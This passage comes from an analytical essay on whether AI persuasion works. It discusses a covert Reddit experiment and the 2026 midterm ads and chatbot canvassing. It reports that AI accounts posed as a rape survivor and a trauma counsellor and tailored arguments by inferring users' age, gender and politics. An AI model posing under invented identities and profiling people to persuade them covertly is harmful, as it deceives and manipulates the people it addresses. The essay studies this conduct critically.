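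The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the author's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts so that the argument could be tailored to them. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments, and no user raised the possibility that an AI had written them. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish the study.

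The forum's members are unusually practised at judging arguments, so their failure to spot the accounts is striking. But some may have been suspicious without saying so, because the forum's rules forbid users from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith. The comparison with human comments also wasn't randomised, and a delta shows only that someone said they had changed their mind.

People on this forum had asked others to try to persuade them, so they didn't need to detect the attempt. They identified the comment that had changed their view by awarding it a delta, but they didn't know that the personal experience behind it was invented.

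### The missing effects

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effects, partly by citing the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races. Foreign governments seem to have done no better. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread.

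The election result is weak evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. Watching an advert is also very different from having a conversation, and many of these adverts showed scenes too absurd to believe, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Experts told CNA that some foreign operations may not be known yet.

Tadepalli's figures on canvassing are more informative. One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who did kept talking for an hour or more. Suppose the chatbots had moved everyone who replied by 13 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as AI moved people in the contest with the debaters. The average opinion of all the voters contacted would have shifted by only 0.2 points, far too little to show up in an election result.

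AI can therefore be highly persuasive in conversation and still have no visible effect on an election. Tadepalli gives a similar explanation, which is that participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention to the AI. The Reddit experiment fits this explanation, because people on that forum had asked for arguments and read them. Kalla's eight-week field experiment, in which covert persuasion barely changed opinions, also fits.

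None of this suggests that people are good at detecting AI persuasion, because people can resist a message without detecting any persuasion in it, as a voter does by deleting a text message unread.
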